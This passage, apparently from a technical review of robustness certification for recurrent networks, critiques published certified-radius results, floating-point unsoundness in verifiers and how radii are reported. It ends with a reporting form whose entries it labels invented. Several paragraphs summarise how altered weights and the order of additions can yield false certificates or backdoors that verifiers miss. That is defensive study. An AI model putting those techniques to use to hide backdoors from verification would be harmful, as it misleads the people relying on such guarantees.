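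A smaller problem is that Cert-RNN's printed search moves ε up or down by 1/8,192 after its final test and returns the new value without testing it. The result is always about 0.00012 above the largest ε that passed, which is 7% of the reported figure for the network with a mean radius of 0.0018. Rerunning the verifier at the radius to be reported avoids this.

### Larger sets and smaller radii

Giving the attacker more options cannot increase a network's true radius. For the same reason, certified accuracy cannot rise with ε, and it cannot exceed accuracy under an attack confined to the same set. RNN-Guard's published results break this last rule, as described earlier.

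The all-frame radius questioned earlier, for Cert-RNN's seven-frame network with 32 hidden units, is 19% larger than the one-frame radius. This would be impossible for exact radii, but it can sometimes happen with radii computed using zonotopes, because a zonotope's bounding lines change with the range and can occasionally fit a larger input set better. With boxes, a larger input set always gives output ranges at least as wide. Even with zonotopes, an average increase of this size would be surprising.

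The difference could also come from using different test samples, since Du and colleagues describe drawing 1,000 inputs at random for each experiment. With the standard deviations they report, the difference between two such means would have a standard error of about 0.00016, and the observed difference, 0.0007, is more than four times that. A smaller sample for the all-frame test could explain it, but a copying error seems more likely because the mean and standard deviation for this network are both 0.0044, the same number as in the suspect four-frame entry.

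### Proofs for real numbers, networks in floating point

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, and $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1.

Outward rounding keeps the verifier's bounds valid despite rounding errors in its own calculation. After each operation, the verifier rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up to numbers it can store, so the interval still contains the exact result. For tanh and sigmoid, it also needs a limit on the error of the library functions that compute them.

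Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of their certificates this way, relying on a measured accuracy for the mathematical library. None of the certificates for their second set of trained models changed. They did not recheck the zonotope and disk results or the box radii for LSTMs and GRUs. Their certificates apply to the network in exact arithmetic, not to a single-precision copy. Some of their probes use ε = 10⁻⁸, but a single-precision embedding coordinate between 0.5 and 1 can only change in steps of about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

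A certified radius is especially sensitive to rounding because the search raises ε until the guaranteed lead is almost zero. At that point, a tiny numerical error can change whether the test passes.

Researchers have exploited such errors since at least 2020. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) constructed adversarial images for verified networks, starting from synthetic inputs. It also showed that someone who can alter a network's weights or architecture can make CROWN return wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

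Tobler and colleagues found a rounding error in the certifier with the equal-scores bug. When a network's weights were extremely small, the certifier rounded the Lipschitz constant to zero and so certified every output at every radius. Their own certifier calculates with exact fractions, and Dafny, a program-verification tool, proves that its code meets a formal definition of robustness.

Their certifier also approaches each matrix's norm from above, whereas power iteration approaches it from below. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose:

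$$M_0=M,\qquad M_{i+1}=M_i^\top M_i,\qquad \|M\|\le\|M_n\|_F^{\,1/2^n}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is never smaller than the norm the certifier needs. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the needed norm is 2, and the successive bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001.

The verified program certified 95.74% of 10,000 digit images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified one. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and its proof still assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic.

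Murray (2026) tested this assumption in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. For the original single-precision networks, false certificates appeared only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the usual radii.

An attacker who chooses the weights can do much more. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier, then cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in single precision the large numbers cause rounding errors. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy and 9,549 certificates, of which at least 24 were false. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced at least 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

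Murray's new certifier requires the top class's lead over the others to exceed the usual Lipschitz limit plus a bound on the rounding error throughout the perturbation set. In single precision, this reduced certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on digits, but from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding error against a double-precision run raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. The theory excludes activations that introduce rounding, such as sigmoid and tanh, so it doesn't yet cover LSTMs.

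Even with outward rounding, a verifier's bounds can exclude the value the deployed network computes, because the order of additions affects the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of a sum of 512 ones, a very large number ω, and −ω. With ω = $2^{53}$ in double precision, adding from left to right gives exactly 512. No step needs rounding, so outward rounding also returns only 512. If the sum starts with ω and ends with −ω, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0.

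They used sums like this to hide backdoors in a digit classifier. One version had 98.11% accuracy in some computing environments and 0.11% in others, and sometimes changing only the number of images processed together switched it. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed both the backdoor triggered by a change of precision and the hardest one based on the order of additions.

Verifying the network's actual code would close this gap, but the tools are not ready. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gave general software verifiers 15 minutes for each of 912 tasks. Most runs ended without an answer, and 3% of the verdicts were wrong. Some tools also stopped at unsupported mathematical functions, which would be a problem for networks that use tanh.

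### Comparing like with like

Rescaling the embeddings changes a certified radius without changing security. Multiply every embedding by $s$ and divide the network's input weights by $s$:

$$x'=s\,x,\qquad W_x'=W_x/s,\qquad W_x'x'=W_xx.$$

The network still computes the same function of the text, but every radius is now $s$ times as large. With $s=2$, the film-review LSTM's radius would rise from 0.0080 to 0.0160, but an attacker who edits words would be just as likely to succeed. If training can change the embeddings, it may enlarge them in this way, because a fixed ε then does less harm.

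Papers should therefore compare defences on the same embeddings, or divide ε by a meaningful distance, such as the distance to the nearest other word. Cert-RNN's radii for web addresses and film reviews are not directly comparable, because one network takes character embeddings as input and the other takes word embeddings. Pixels have a natural scale, so a radius of 0.0157 for values between 0 and 1 can be read as about 4 of the 255 brightness steps.

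Du and colleagues certify only the inputs that each network classifies correctly, so a network can get a higher mean radius by misclassifying difficult inputs. Suppose one network classifies ten inputs correctly, eight with a radius of 0.05 and two with 0.005. Its mean radius is 0.041. A second network that is identical on the first eight but misclassifies the other two has a mean of 0.05. Counting each misclassified input as zero lowers the second network's mean to 0.040, slightly below the first's.

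The means in their training comparison also come from different samples. The figures for the ordinary networks match the main results, which used 1,000 inputs, while the trained networks were tested on 500. On film reviews, training with Cert-RNN's bounds gave a mean radius 0.0005 larger than training with IBP. If the trained networks' radii vary as much as the ordinary network's, each mean over 500 inputs has a standard error of about 0.0004. Repeating the experiment reduces that uncertainty, as would using the same inputs for both networks, but the table gives no measure of spread.

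The same mean radius can correspond to different numbers of safe inputs at a particular ε. If half the inputs have a radius of 0.04 and the rest have zero, the mean is 0.02, the same as when every input has a radius of 0.02. At ε = 0.015, certified accuracy is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. At ε = 0.03, it is 50% in the first case and 0% in the second. Du and colleagues' plot of the certified share at many values of ε is therefore more informative than their table of means.

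They also express their 1.86-fold gain over POPQORN as a ratio of volumes. In 392 dimensions that ratio is $1.86^{392}$, more than $10^{105}$, but the attacker's permitted change per pixel is only 1.86 times as large.

### What an embedding ball means for text

Since a small certified ball may contain no other word, a program should count the words inside each one.

In Cert-RNN, Du and colleagues give words outside the vocabulary random embeddings, drawing each of the 100 coordinates uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. The chance that two such words differ by at most 0.0080 is 7.8% in a given coordinate and about 1 in $10^{110}$ in all 100. A certificate at that radius therefore does not cover replacing one unknown word, such as a misspelling, with another.

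Boxes drawn around synonyms avoid this problem only at full size. Xie and Alanwar sometimes shrink the box toward the original word by a factor ε between 0 and 1. The box contains every listed synonym at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.5 it reaches only half as far in each direction and may contain none of them. A certificate at ε = 0.5 therefore does not mean that the network is safe against half of the substitutions.

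Balls and synonym boxes both keep the number of words fixed, so they exclude inserting or deleting a word. They also exclude splitting "stupid" into "stu pid", which adds a time step. If a program keeps only the first 512 words of a long review, inserting 20 words near the start also removes the last 20 of the original 512. Edit-distance certificates cover some of these changes, but an embedding radius cannot be converted into an edit-distance certificate.

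A ball also contains points that no text produces, so when a certificate fails, evaluators should try an attack with real text edits before concluding that the network is fragile.

### A short form for reporting a result

The entries below are invented, but they give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Network | One-layer LSTM, 32 hidden units, 82% clean accuracy |
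| Perturbation set | Every word's embedding may change by up to ε in ℓ∞; number of words fixed |
| Input scale | 100-coordinate embeddings, not rescaled; median ℓ∞ distance to the nearest other word 0.2 |
| Test inputs | 1,000 drawn at random, including misclassified ones |
| Certified accuracy | 61% at ε = 0.01; 44% at ε = 0.02 |
| Certified radius | Median 0.016, counting misclassified inputs as zero |
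| Accuracy under attack | 70% at ε = 0.01, same inputs and perturbation set |
| Verifier | Name and version; bounds the difference of scores; rerun at every reported radius |
| Arithmetic | Verifier in double precision with outward rounding; rounding in the deployed single-precision network not covered |
| Changes not covered | Insertions, deletions, longer reviews, and substitutes outside the ball |
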